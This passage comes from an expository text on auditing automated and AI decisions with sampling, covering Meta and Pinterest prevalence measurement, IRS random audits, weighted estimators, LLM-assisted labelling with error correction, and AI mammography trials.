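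Meta estimates how much rule-breaking content it misses with a measure called prevalence, the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content. It samples views from across Facebook and Instagram, and people label the post seen in each one. Because the sample comes from what users saw, it can include posts that a model wrongly cleared, that no software flagged, or that a reviewer approved.

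An older measure, the "proactive rate", shows why the sample is necessary. It is the share of removed hate speech that Meta's software found before anyone reported it. The rate had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but Rosen, a Meta vice president, acknowledged in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, his 2021 defence of the company's record, that it can't show what the company is missing. Like the overturn rate in the invented system, it covers only the cases that someone or something caught.

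Meta also samples the posts it has removed to estimate its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes this figure as an estimate with a 95% confidence range. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the latest, for the first half of 2026.

| Measure | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
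|---|---|---|
| Precision, Facebook | More than 90% | About 91% |
| Precision, Instagram | More than 87% | About 92% |
| Prevalence of nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

The 2025 precision figures are for the third quarter, and the prevalence figures are for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall in nudity to language models and the rise in violent content to real-world events.

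If Meta sampled views uniformly at random, it would need about 1.15 million labelled views to narrow a rate down to between 0.07% and 0.08%. It can use fewer because it samples more heavily in places where some violations are more common.

For the rarest violations, Meta finds too few examples to give a range, so it reports only an upper limit. It illustrates this with a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, or no more than 4 in every 10,000 views. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 7,500 randomly chosen views would support that limit. Meta warns that such limits can shift by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change.

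Prevalence combines the mistakes of the models that clear the queue with those of every other part of the system, and it counts a harmful post with 10,000 views a thousand times as much as one with ten, so it doesn't measure the models' own error rate. It also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. To measure the models' error rate, Meta would have to sample the posts they cleared. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to evaluate every deployed model continuously but doesn't publish an error rate for cleared posts.

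Changes in labelling have repeatedly moved the results by more than the published ranges. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook to better training for its labellers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a similar reason for an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram. Later that year, new training and review procedures raised the same Instagram figure from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The two ranges don't overlap, although Meta doesn't think that people were seeing more nudity. The earlier labellers had probably missed about a third of what the later ones found, and confidence intervals don't measure that kind of error.

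Two people label some of Meta's samples, and a third settles disagreements. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. AI could label far more views than people can, which would help most with rare violations. But if the labelling model misses the same harmful posts as the moderation models, measured prevalence will fall. The two language models in Huang and colleagues' test missed the same merchants. To detect shared errors, people would have to label a random part of the sample independently. Meta writes that its experts remain in charge of measuring performance, but its key takeaways for the first half of 2026 don't mention how it used AI in the measurements.

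An audit also measures errors only by the operator's own rules. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025. Over roughly the same period, Meta reported steady prevalence for most kinds of violation. Both could be true, because the group counted comments while Meta counts views, and a comment that Meta's rules allow doesn't add to prevalence even if it is hateful.

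### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long combined targeted audits with random ones. It audited only 0.3% of people who filed returns for tax year 2021 (Sahadi, 2026, *What are your chances of being audited*). The agency most often chooses returns to audit with a scoring formula that picks out those likely to contain errors. If it audited only those returns, it would learn little about errors the formula misses.

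The IRS's National Research Program audits a random sample drawn from groups of similar taxpayers. The *National Research Program Overview* (2023) tells examiners to record every adjustment, however small and whether it favours the taxpayer or the government, because one taxpayer in the sample can represent thousands. The IRS uses the results to update its scoring formula. Returns with no errors are "just as important" for this as returns with large ones, since the formula has to recognise accurate returns too. The IRS's *Campus Compliance Operations Site* (2026) requires staff to open an examination of every return in the sample, apart from listed exclusions, which avoids the problem of skipped cases.

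The IRS uses the sample to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. For 2014 to 2016 it was $496 billion a year, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Based on examiners' findings alone, the estimate for underreporting by individuals was $145 billion a year, but it rose to $278 billion after the IRS adjusted statistically for what examiners had missed.

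The IRS believes that trained examiners, working on a sample designed for research, found only about half of the underreported tax. That estimate comes from a model of differences in skill between examiners, and the IRS hadn't analysed why they missed so much. If auditors of AI decisions do no better, the error rate they report could be half the true one.

The sample has also shrunk.

| Tax year | Returns in the random audit programme |
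|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2007–2014 | 12,500–14,200 a year |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

The IRS cut the programme's sample from 14,000 returns to 4,000, which it attributes to falling resources. The smaller sample makes confidence intervals nearly twice as wide, and the effect is worse for small groups. The number of claims in the sample for a tax credit for low-income workers fell from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500.

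The IRS hopes to make the smaller sample more useful by using AI models to help choose it. In 2021, 1,500 of the 4,000 returns came from a draw in which every return had some chance of selection. The other 2,500 were returns that the models expected to produce large tax changes. This second set may recover more money, but on its own, like any targeted audit, it leaves out the returns that weren't flagged. GAO found that the IRS had adopted the new method for future samples before evaluating it. The IRS's *Classification of NRP Returns* (2023) records a related change in wording, from choosing returns "randomly" to choosing them "statistically".

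### Sampling discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers use a random sample for a similar purpose. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of hundreds of thousands. Software ranks the documents, and lawyers read only those that seem relevant. In an elusion test, lawyers then read a random sample of the remaining documents. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

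Suppose lawyers find 3,000 relevant documents among the 20,000 they read, and 5 more in a sample of 1,000 from the 80,000 they discarded. The elusion rate is 0.5%, so the discarded pile holds about 400 relevant documents, and the search found about 88% of the total. If the lawyers had found only 400 relevant documents, the same elusion rate would mean they had missed about half. Allowing for sampling error, they could in that case have found anywhere from 30% to 75%.

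Even if automated cases have an error rate of only 0.5%, an operator needs to compare the resulting number of errors with the number that reviewers catch.

### Cost

Audits are an inefficient way to catch errors. In world B, an hour of auditing finds only a fifth as many as an hour on the queue. The benefit comes from acting on what the audit finds. Once the operator in world B has discovered the branch, it can send the branch's 1,000 purchases a month to people, which takes 50 hours and catches 800 errors. The audit takes another 50 hours, and the total of 100 is well below the 400 hours the operator would have been willing to spend to catch that many errors.

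In world A, the audit uses 1,000 reviews a month and finds 5 errors, which justify only 50 of those reviews. The other 950 provide reassurance. That may be worthwhile once, since nobody could have known in advance which world it was. It is harder to justify every month, and a sensible operator might reduce the audit to 200 cases after a few good results. Audits of that size would still detect a large change but would miss many small groups.

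Tighter budgets can leave fewer staff for audits. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the IRS had 17,517 auditing and collection staff in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. Random audits take time that these staff could spend on people who probably owe money. They also make honest people find their records. Most audits of AI decisions avoid this burden because a reviewer can check the case without contacting the customer.

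### Delay

Audits find mistakes after they have taken effect, sometimes long after. The IRS published its tax gap estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, because examiners had to finish the audits first. Its later figures are projections that generally assume compliance rates haven't changed since then. The projected gap of $688 billion for 2021 therefore reflects a larger economy and can't be used to tell whether compliance has changed. *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) reports that the agency has postponed its next figure. *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the 2022 estimate was still the latest in November, and cites the economist Paul Krugman's complaint that the delay makes it hard to judge the effect of recent staff cuts.

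Audits can be much faster when a reviewer needs only a few minutes per case. In the earlier example of drift, the error rate among automated cases rose from 3% to 7% without changing the review log. If the operator spreads 1,000 audits over the month, each week's sample has about 233 cases, with about 7 errors before the change and 16 after it. If the operator investigated whenever a week's sample had 13 or more errors, there would be a false alarm about one week in forty and a more than 80% chance of noticing the change in its first week.

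Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the error rate rose from 3% to 4%, a comparison of two monthly audits would show a statistically clear difference less than a quarter of the time. Audits can also miss brief problems when results are averaged over a long period. A bug at Meta more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very short time in late 2025, and a sample spread over the whole quarter would contain few posts from those days.

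### Rare, severe errors

Random audits work worst for errors that are rare and serious. Suppose 8 of the 80,000 automated cases each month contain a mistake that could ruin a customer. A monthly audit of 1,000 cases would miss all 8 about 90% of the time. Over a year, 12,000 audits would have a 30% chance of finding none of the 96 errors. If they found none, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.025%, or 240 such errors a year.

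That limit can still be useful. For an operator who can tolerate 240 of these errors a year, it is evidence that the system is good enough. For one who can't, the audit doesn't justify automating the cases. A company that reports "no serious errors found" without the limit makes the system sound safer than the evidence supports. Doing more random audits isn't practical, because a 95% chance of finding even one of the month's 8 errors takes 1,250 hours, more than the whole queue takes. To find such errors in a reasonable amount of time, the operator has to check more of the cases where they are likely, or learn of them from their consequences.

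## Sampling some cases more often and correcting for it

An operator can audit some automated cases more often than others and still estimate the overall error rate correctly on average. This requires giving every automated case a known, nonzero chance of selection and weighting each label by the inverse of that chance. Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of selection.

Software calculates each case's chance of being reviewed, draws a random number to decide whether to review it, and records the chance next to the label. Cases that staff escalate don't fit this scheme, because nobody knows the chance that a customer would phone to complain. The operator should still review them, but they count towards the estimate only if the random draw also picked them.

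Suppose the operator in world B audits 500 cases from each of the two automated score bands.

| Score band | Automated cases | Chance of audit | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 20,000 | 1 in 40 | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Above 0.95 | 60,000 | 1 in 120 | 10 | 120 | 1,200 |

Pooling the two samples gives 40 errors in 1,000 cases, or 4%. That is too high, because the lower band supplies half of the sample but only a quarter of the automated cases. Weighting gives 2,400 errors in 80,000 cases, which is the true rate of 3%.

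The equal split finds 40 errors, compared with about 30 in a simple random audit, but the 95% interval for the overall error rate is still 1.9% to 4.1%. The lower band's error rate becomes more certain, which helps a team set its threshold, but the upper band gets fewer audits and each error found there counts three times as much as one in the lower band.

The most precise split, called Neyman allocation, assigns audits to each band in proportion to the band's size times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is its error rate. Here it puts about 360 of the 1,000 audits in the lower band and 640 in the upper one, which gives the same precision as about 1,080 random audits. The gain is small because the scores don't separate right from wrong answers very well above the threshold.

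Better information about where the errors are would help more. If the operator already suspected the branch that resells stationery, the same rule would give 35 audits to its 1,000 purchases and 965 to everything else. These 1,000 audits would be as precise as about 1,400 random ones, and the operator would find errors in about 28 of the 35. The operator needs rough error rates to set the split, and usually has to get them from a small first round of audits.

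### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, a site where people collect and share images, uses this method every day to measure prevalence, as Meta does with its own samples. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the system chooses posts. It gives post $j$ the weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

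where $C_j$ is the number of views the post received that day and $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect the choice, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ is a floor that keeps every post's chance above zero, even if its risk score is almost zero. A post without a score gets a stand-in such as the day's median, so new posts stay in the draw.

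The chance $p_j$ that any one draw picks post $j$ is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If $Y_i$ is 1 when sampled post $i$ breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

With Pinterest's settings, the view counts cancel out, and each sampled post counts in proportion to $1/(s_i + \epsilon)$. Suppose 100 sampled posts include 40 with a risk score of 0.8, half of which break the rule, and 60 with a score of 0.05, none of which do. Then 20% of the sample breaks the rule, but each low-risk post counts 16 times as much as a high-risk one, so the estimated prevalence is 20/(40 + 60 × 16), or 2%.

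Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

where $a_i$ is the amount that post $i$ counts. For the 100 posts it is about 65. The formula ignores the benefit of finding more violations, so Pinterest's dashboards also show how many the sample contains. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as when the system sampled by views alone.

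Dobi and colleagues tested different values of $\gamma$ on 300,000 artificial posts, about 0.5% of which broke a rule, with a sample of 10,000.

| $\gamma$ | Effective sample size | Width of the 95% interval, relative to $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 4,300 | 1 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.85 |
| 4 | About 100 | 2.9 |

At $\gamma = 4$, a fifth of the sampled posts broke the rule, compared with 1.9% at $\gamma = 1$, but the interval was nearly three times as wide because a few low-risk posts with very large weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest $\gamma$ that yields enough violations. When they made the risk scores less accurate in another simulation, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the interval widened by 27% after a moderate decline in accuracy and by 63% after a severe one.

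A language model labels the sampled posts. It receives the images, the text and an expert-reviewed description of the rule, and returns a verdict with a reason. Pinterest reports that this produces labels about 15 times faster than human review alone, at less than a tenth of the cost. It samples 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy, enough to detect a 5% to 6.5% week-to-week change in prevalence. At the invented system's rate of 20 cases an hour, people would need 2,500 hours to label 50,000 posts.

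The labels are roughly as good as one trained reviewer's. A majority vote of three language models had F1 scores 1.8 and 0.6 points below a single reviewer's in two policy areas, measured against experts' verdicts. Single models varied much more, with one model's recall 14 points below the reviewer's and another's 8 points above. People check a random part of each day's sample to catch changes in the models' labelling. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with other measurements.

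### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

Even a very accurate labeller can badly distort the measured rate of something rare. Let $r$ be the share of violations that the labeller catches and $f$ the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. If the true prevalence is $\theta$, the measured prevalence is

$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\theta + f(1 - \theta)$$

Suppose 0.1% of views go to posts that break a rule, the labeller catches 90% of violations, and its false-positive rate $f$ is also 0.1%. In a million views, it flags 900 of the 1,000 violating ones and wrongly flags 999 of the others. About half of its flags are wrong, and the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true figure.

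Missed violations matter less here. A labeller that caught only half of the violations but had the same false-positive rate would give an estimate of 0.15%. Pinterest therefore adjusts the labeller's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping the share of violations it catches above a minimum.

If the operator knows $r$ and $f$, solving the equation for $\theta$ recovers the true rate:

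$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}$$

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It also gives different error rates for the two worlds of the invented system described earlier, where both audits recorded 15 errors in 1,000 cases. In world A, the auditors wrongly overturned 1% of right answers, so the corrected rate is (1.5% − 1%)/(1 − 0.01), or about 0.5%. In world B, they missed half of the wrong answers, so the corrected rate is 1.5%/0.5, or 3%.

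The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If Pinterest's labeller had a false-positive rate of 0.15% in the example and the company believed it was 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.16% instead of 0.1%. Estimating the false-positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points would take expert reviews of about 96,000 randomly chosen harmless posts. Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

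The rates $r$ and $f$ also have to be accurate for the posts that people see. Labellers may make more mistakes on risky or widely viewed posts, so a test set assembled for convenience can give the wrong values. Pinterest draws its validation posts by the same random method as its main sample and weights them the same way. One false positive on a low-risk post can noticeably raise a day's estimate, so when the estimate suddenly rises, the team has the same posts labelled again and sends experts the violations that affect the estimate most.

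### Combining predictions with audits

A weighted audit ignores the model's answers on cases that nobody audited. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use them to estimate quantities such as the average of a label over all $n$ cases:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(X_i) + \bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\right]$$

Here $X_i$ is what the model knows about case $i$, $f(X_i)$ is its prediction, $Y_i$ is the correct label, $\pi(X_i)$ is the case's chance of selection, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person labels the case and 0 otherwise. The first term uses every prediction as if it were correct. The second uses the labelled cases to estimate the predictions' total error, so the result is right on average however bad the model is.

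Suppose the accountants in world B want to know what share of the 80,000 automated purchases belongs in office supplies. The model puts 27,000 there, or 33.75%. That includes the branch's 800 purchases, which belong in inventory, and we assume none of the model's other errors involve office supplies. A random audit of 1,000 purchases would find about 10 of the 800. Each audited purchase represents 80, so finding 10 would lower the estimate by 800 purchases to the true share, 32.75%. The 95% interval is about ±0.7 points, compared with ±2.9 if the accountants ignored the model's answers.

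The method works well here because the model is usually right about the question. It helps much less in estimating the model's own error rate, because the prediction for each case would then be the chance of error implied by the score, and the score contains little information about which automated answers are wrong. In world B, the method would narrow the interval by less than 1%.

The variance of the estimate also shows which cases to label:

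$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1 - \pi(X)}{\pi(X)}\,\bigl(Y - f(X)\bigr)^2\right]$$

For a given number of labels, the variance of the corrected estimate is smallest when a case's chance of selection is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on cases like it. Nobody knows that size in advance, so Zrnic and Candès use the model's uncertainty instead.

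They tested the method on a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, estimating how many adults approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. A model predicted each person's answer from details such as age, education and party. To get an interval of the same width, the method needed over 85% fewer answers than a random sample without predictions, and about 25% fewer than a random sample combined with predictions. Most of the reduction came from the predictions, and the rest from choosing whom to ask.

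Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, applied the method to labels from GPT-4o. As human labels arrive, software estimates how the model's stated confidence relates to its errors and uses the estimate to choose more texts for people to label. One test used 2,300 news headlines about global warming to find out whether those with words such as "expert" and "proven" were more or less likely to support the view that global warming is a serious concern.

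With 500 human labels, the combined estimate was about as precise as one from 1,010 human labels alone. In 100 trials, intervals based only on GPT-4o's labels never contained the true answer, and those labels reversed the direction of the relationship, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more often on these headlines than on the study's other two kinds of text. Across five estimates, the combined method was as precise as using human labels alone would have been with 30% to 319% more labels than the researchers collected.

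### Limiting the errors in a set of labels

Some teams need correct labels for individual cases, for example because they want to train a model on them. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, offer a procedure, called PAC labeling, that limits the share of wrong labels in a finished dataset. The team chooses the limit and the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The steps are:

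1. Draw cases at random, with known chances, and have experts label them.
2. For each possible threshold, use those labels to calculate an upper bound on the share of the dataset that would be wrong if the team accepted the model's more confident answers.
3. Choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while the bound stays within the limit.
4. Have experts label everything else.

Dong and Shinnou's method also chooses a threshold from an upper limit, but its limit applies only to the automated answers and grows with the number of thresholds tested. PAC labeling counts wrong labels in the whole dataset. Loosening the threshold cannot reduce that number, so the procedure needs no extra allowance for testing many thresholds.

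One experiment used news headlines that experts had already classified as misinformation or real. GPT-4o labelled the headlines and gave its confidence in each label. The researchers set a limit of 5% wrong labels and accepted a 5% chance of exceeding it.

| Method | Expert labels saved | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Use GPT-4o for everything | 100% | 18.6% |
| Accept answers with confidence above 90% | 50.4% | 7.1% |
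| Accept answers with confidence above 95% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| PAC labeling | 18.1% | 3.8% |

The error stayed below 3.8% in 95% of 1,000 runs. With one fixed threshold, the error exceeded the limit, and the other threshold saved almost no labels. The team couldn't have known either of these things without labels. Experts still had to label more than four-fifths of the headlines. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the procedure saved about 60% of the labels.

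Like Dong and Shinnou's limit, this one doesn't protect small groups. With a limit of 5%, the procedure could lower world B's threshold to about 0.80. The automated answers would then include 2,400 + 2,000 = 4,400 errors, or 4.4% of the 100,000 cases, including the branch's 800.

Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case where a model is always wrong but confident about one group, and always right but unsure about another. Experts would label the whole second group unnecessarily. They propose adjusting the scores separately for each group, using a small labelled sample. When they grouped news articles by the political leaning of their source, the saving on a test of political bias rose from 13.7% to 16.7%. The branch in world B would need the same adjustment, which requires a record of which branch made each purchase.

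### What a check of flagged records misses

Teams often check a model's labels by reading some of the cases it flagged. That measures how often a flag is right, but it can't show what the model failed to flag. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) measured the consequences with 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. A small language model labeled each job as fully remote or not, and Farahat used the labels to estimate the pay premium for remote jobs.

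The model flagged 2,450 postings, and judging by their text, about 95% of the flags were correct. But it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. In comparable groups of postings, the missed jobs paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. The model tended to catch remote jobs when a short posting mentioned remote work at the top, and to miss them when a long posting mentioned it only once. Longer postings were usually for better-paid jobs.

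The table shows the estimated pay gap with different versions of the labels. The gaps are differences in the logarithm of pay, so 0.10 means roughly 10%.

| Labels | Estimated pay gap |
|---|---|
| Employer's own marking | 0.150 |
| Language model | 0.086 |
| Language model, without its false flags | 0.077 |
| Language model, without its misses | 0.153 |
| Same number of misses, chosen at random | 0.128 |

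Correcting the misses removes the bias, but correcting the false flags, the only errors a check of flagged postings can find, doesn't improve the estimate at all. About two-thirds of the bias comes from which jobs the model missed and a third from how many it missed. More data wouldn't help either. In 200 repeated samples of the same size, the usual 95% interval never contained the true gap.

Farahat corrects for this with a weighted audit of 650 postings. The audit divides postings into ten groups by how likely the model is to flag them, and samples both flagged and unflagged postings in each group. A person and a language model labelled the sample without seeing the pay. Adding the weighted differences between their labels and the original ones gives a pay gap of about 0.14, close to the figure from employers' markings, which the correction doesn't use. The interval is wide, from roughly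 0.08 to 0.19, and labelling more postings with the model wouldn't narrow it much.

Hiding the pay may have mattered. In an earlier round, the person could see the pay, and the share of postings they classified as remote rose with pay about three times as steeply as when they read the same postings without it. With only 200 postings, this is suggestive at best.

The audit also found problems that better reading couldn't fix. About half of the missed postings gave the model no information about where the work was done. Most of the postings that it seemed to flag wrongly were remote, but the employer hadn't ticked the box. The largest unflagged group was 28,500 postings with no word suggesting remote work. The readers checked 336 of these and found no remote jobs, so by the rule of three, fewer than 0.9% of the group are remote. An operator who reads only fraud alerts, or only the posts that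 a model removed, can't make this kind of estimate because they read no unflagged cases.

### Very small chances of selection

Weighted estimates are right on average, but if some cases have a tiny chance of an audit, most individual estimates can be far from that average. Suppose the operator in world B audits 1,000 automated cases a month and sets each case's chance of an audit in proportion to one minus its score. A case with a score of 0.97 has a 1 in 80 chance, the same as in a simple random audit. A case with a score of 0.999 has a 1 in 2,400 chance, so an error found in it counts as 2,400 errors, which is the true total for the whole month.

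If 100 of the month's errors had scores of 0.999, the audit would find none of them in 96% of months, and its estimate would be slightly too low. In nearly all the other months, it would find one, and its estimate would roughly double. Those 100 errors would add more variance than the total variance of a simple random audit drawn from all 80,000 cases. Targeting by score would therefore give a less reliable estimate than no targeting, because of the errors the system is most confident about.

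Setting a minimum chance of selection prevents this. Zrnic and Candès do so by mixing the targeted rule with a uniform one, often half and half. In the example, a case with a score of 0.999 would then have a chance of about 1 in 155, and an error there would count as 155 errors.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture from data. Their method uses some labels to learn where the model makes mistakes, then picks the mixture with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for errors in what it learned. If the uncertainty scores are poor, the mixture is close to uniform sampling.

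On the Pew survey, with a model trained on little data, targeting by uncertainty gave less precise estimates than choosing people at random, and the mixture did better than both. Theory guarantees that the mixture does no worse than either only when samples are large and the errors are well estimated. The result also depends on how much inaccuracy the researchers allow for, an amount they chose by testing on data. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning a sampling rule that changes smoothly with the uncertainty scores.

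### A labeller with the same blind spot

Random selection and careful weighting don't help if the labeller repeats the system's mistakes. Suppose the operator in world B uses a language model to label all 80,000 automated cases, and the model, like the system, wrongly assigns the branch's purchases to office supplies. The model finds the other 1,600 errors but misses the branch's 800, so the operator reports an error rate of 2%. This figure has no sampling error, because every case has a label.

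The Rogan–Gladen correction could fix the figure if the operator knew that the labeller catches only two-thirds of confident errors. But an operator who tested the labeller on past overturns would probably overestimate its catch rate, because those errors come from the queue and the branch's purchases never reach the queue. Using a labeller from a different company may reduce the overlap in errors. Pinterest keeps its labeller separate from the models that enforce its rules. But models from different developers still share some errors, as the tests of agreement between language models showed.

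Human labels for a random sample can correct the language model's labels in the same way that they correct a model's predictions. If people independently audit 1,000 of the 80,000 cases, they will find about 10 errors that the language model passed. Each counts as 80, which adds 800 errors to the language model's 1,600 and brings the estimated error rate to 3%. The 95% interval is about ±0.6 percentage points, compared with ±1.1 for the 1,000 human labels alone, so the language model's labels are useful even though it misses some errors.

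The people need information that the labeller lacked. If they saw only the vendor, the amount and the description, they would also put the branch's purchases in office supplies. If they can see which branch made each purchase, all 10 of the errors they add will come from the same branch.

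## Outcomes, complaints, second models and targeted searches

Audits take reviewers' time, and most operators have other ways to learn about automated cases. Some mistakes are discovered through their consequences or through customer complaints. An operator can also run a second model on the same cases or have people search for errors. These methods can find more errors per hour of work than a random audit, but they find some kinds of error much more readily than others.

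### Outcomes that arrive later

Breast cancer screening has a check that doesn't depend on who read the exam. If screening misses a cancer, the woman or her doctor may find it before her next scheduled exam, and doctors then call it an interval cancer. In the Dutch study described earlier, the AI model classified a 52-year-old woman's exam as certainly normal when she had an early cancer. If that system had been in use, the mistake would have shown up only as an interval cancer or at a later screening.

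Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned half of the women to standard screening, where two radiologists read every exam. For the other half, an AI system scored each exam from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this procedure cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

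| Measure | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to check that AI didn't raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the top of the interval was below the 20% limit. The 12% fall could be due to chance.

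Some interval cancers occur under any method of screening, so without the comparison group, a count of 82 wouldn't show whether the AI was doing harm. Most operators have no such group and can only compare with earlier years, when other conditions may have differed. The last women joined in December 2022, but the results didn't appear until January 2026, by which time an operator might have replaced the model.

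Interval cancers are only some of the cancers that screening misses. Sensitivity in the trial is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never caused symptoms, and the trial's measure doesn't count such cancers as misses in the standard group.

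A longer follow-up changes the results a great deal. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google AI system on 115,973 past exams from five British screening services. They counted every cancer doctors found in these women within 39 months, a period that includes the next routine screening.

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Flagged by the AI at the first exam | Share |
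|---|---|---|---|
| At the first exam | 876 | About 800 | 91.3% |
| Before the next exam | 336 | 84 | 25.0% |
| At the next exam, about three years later | 789 | About 198 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | About 1,082 | 54.1% |

The 91.3% covers only cancers that human readers caught, so it has the same weakness as any figure based on reviewed cases. The first human reader flagged 43.7% of all 2,001 cancers, so the AI did better over the full period.

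Even this study had gaps in its outcome data. Local records of interval cancers were incomplete, so the researchers added known cases until each service matched its rate in national records. They also left out women who had neither a later screening nor a cancer diagnosis, and those women may differ from the ones who came back.

Kelly and colleagues ran the system at 12 sites for about eight weeks without letting it affect anyone's care. They couldn't wait three years to set its threshold, so they used the recall rate, the share of women the AI would call back for more tests. After two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers adjusted the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Recall rates are available within days and can reveal some kinds of drift. But the recall rate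 would also fall if the AI missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which could look like an improvement.

A bad outcome doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, had three radiologists re-examine the screening images for 46 interval cancers in Norway. The radiologists found obvious signs of cancer in eight, subtle signs in ten, and vague signs that didn't justify a recall in nine. In the other 19 they saw nothing that justified a recall. An AI model gave 19 of the 46 exams a low risk score, and only one of those had obvious signs. An operator who counted all 19 low scores as avoidable errors would overcount the model's mistakes.

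Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) classified 31.1% of 119 Swiss cases as potentially missed in a similar review, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. The Norwegian radiologists knew where each cancer had appeared, which probably made the signs easier to see than at the original screening.

Later outcomes can also reveal reviewers' mistakes. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a British study of 50,000 women in which an AI tool replaced the second reader and people settled the disagreements. They overruled many of the tool's false alarms, but they also overruled its warnings about some women who turned out to have cancer before or at their next screening. A log of the reviewers' decisions would have recorded those correct warnings as the AI's mistakes.

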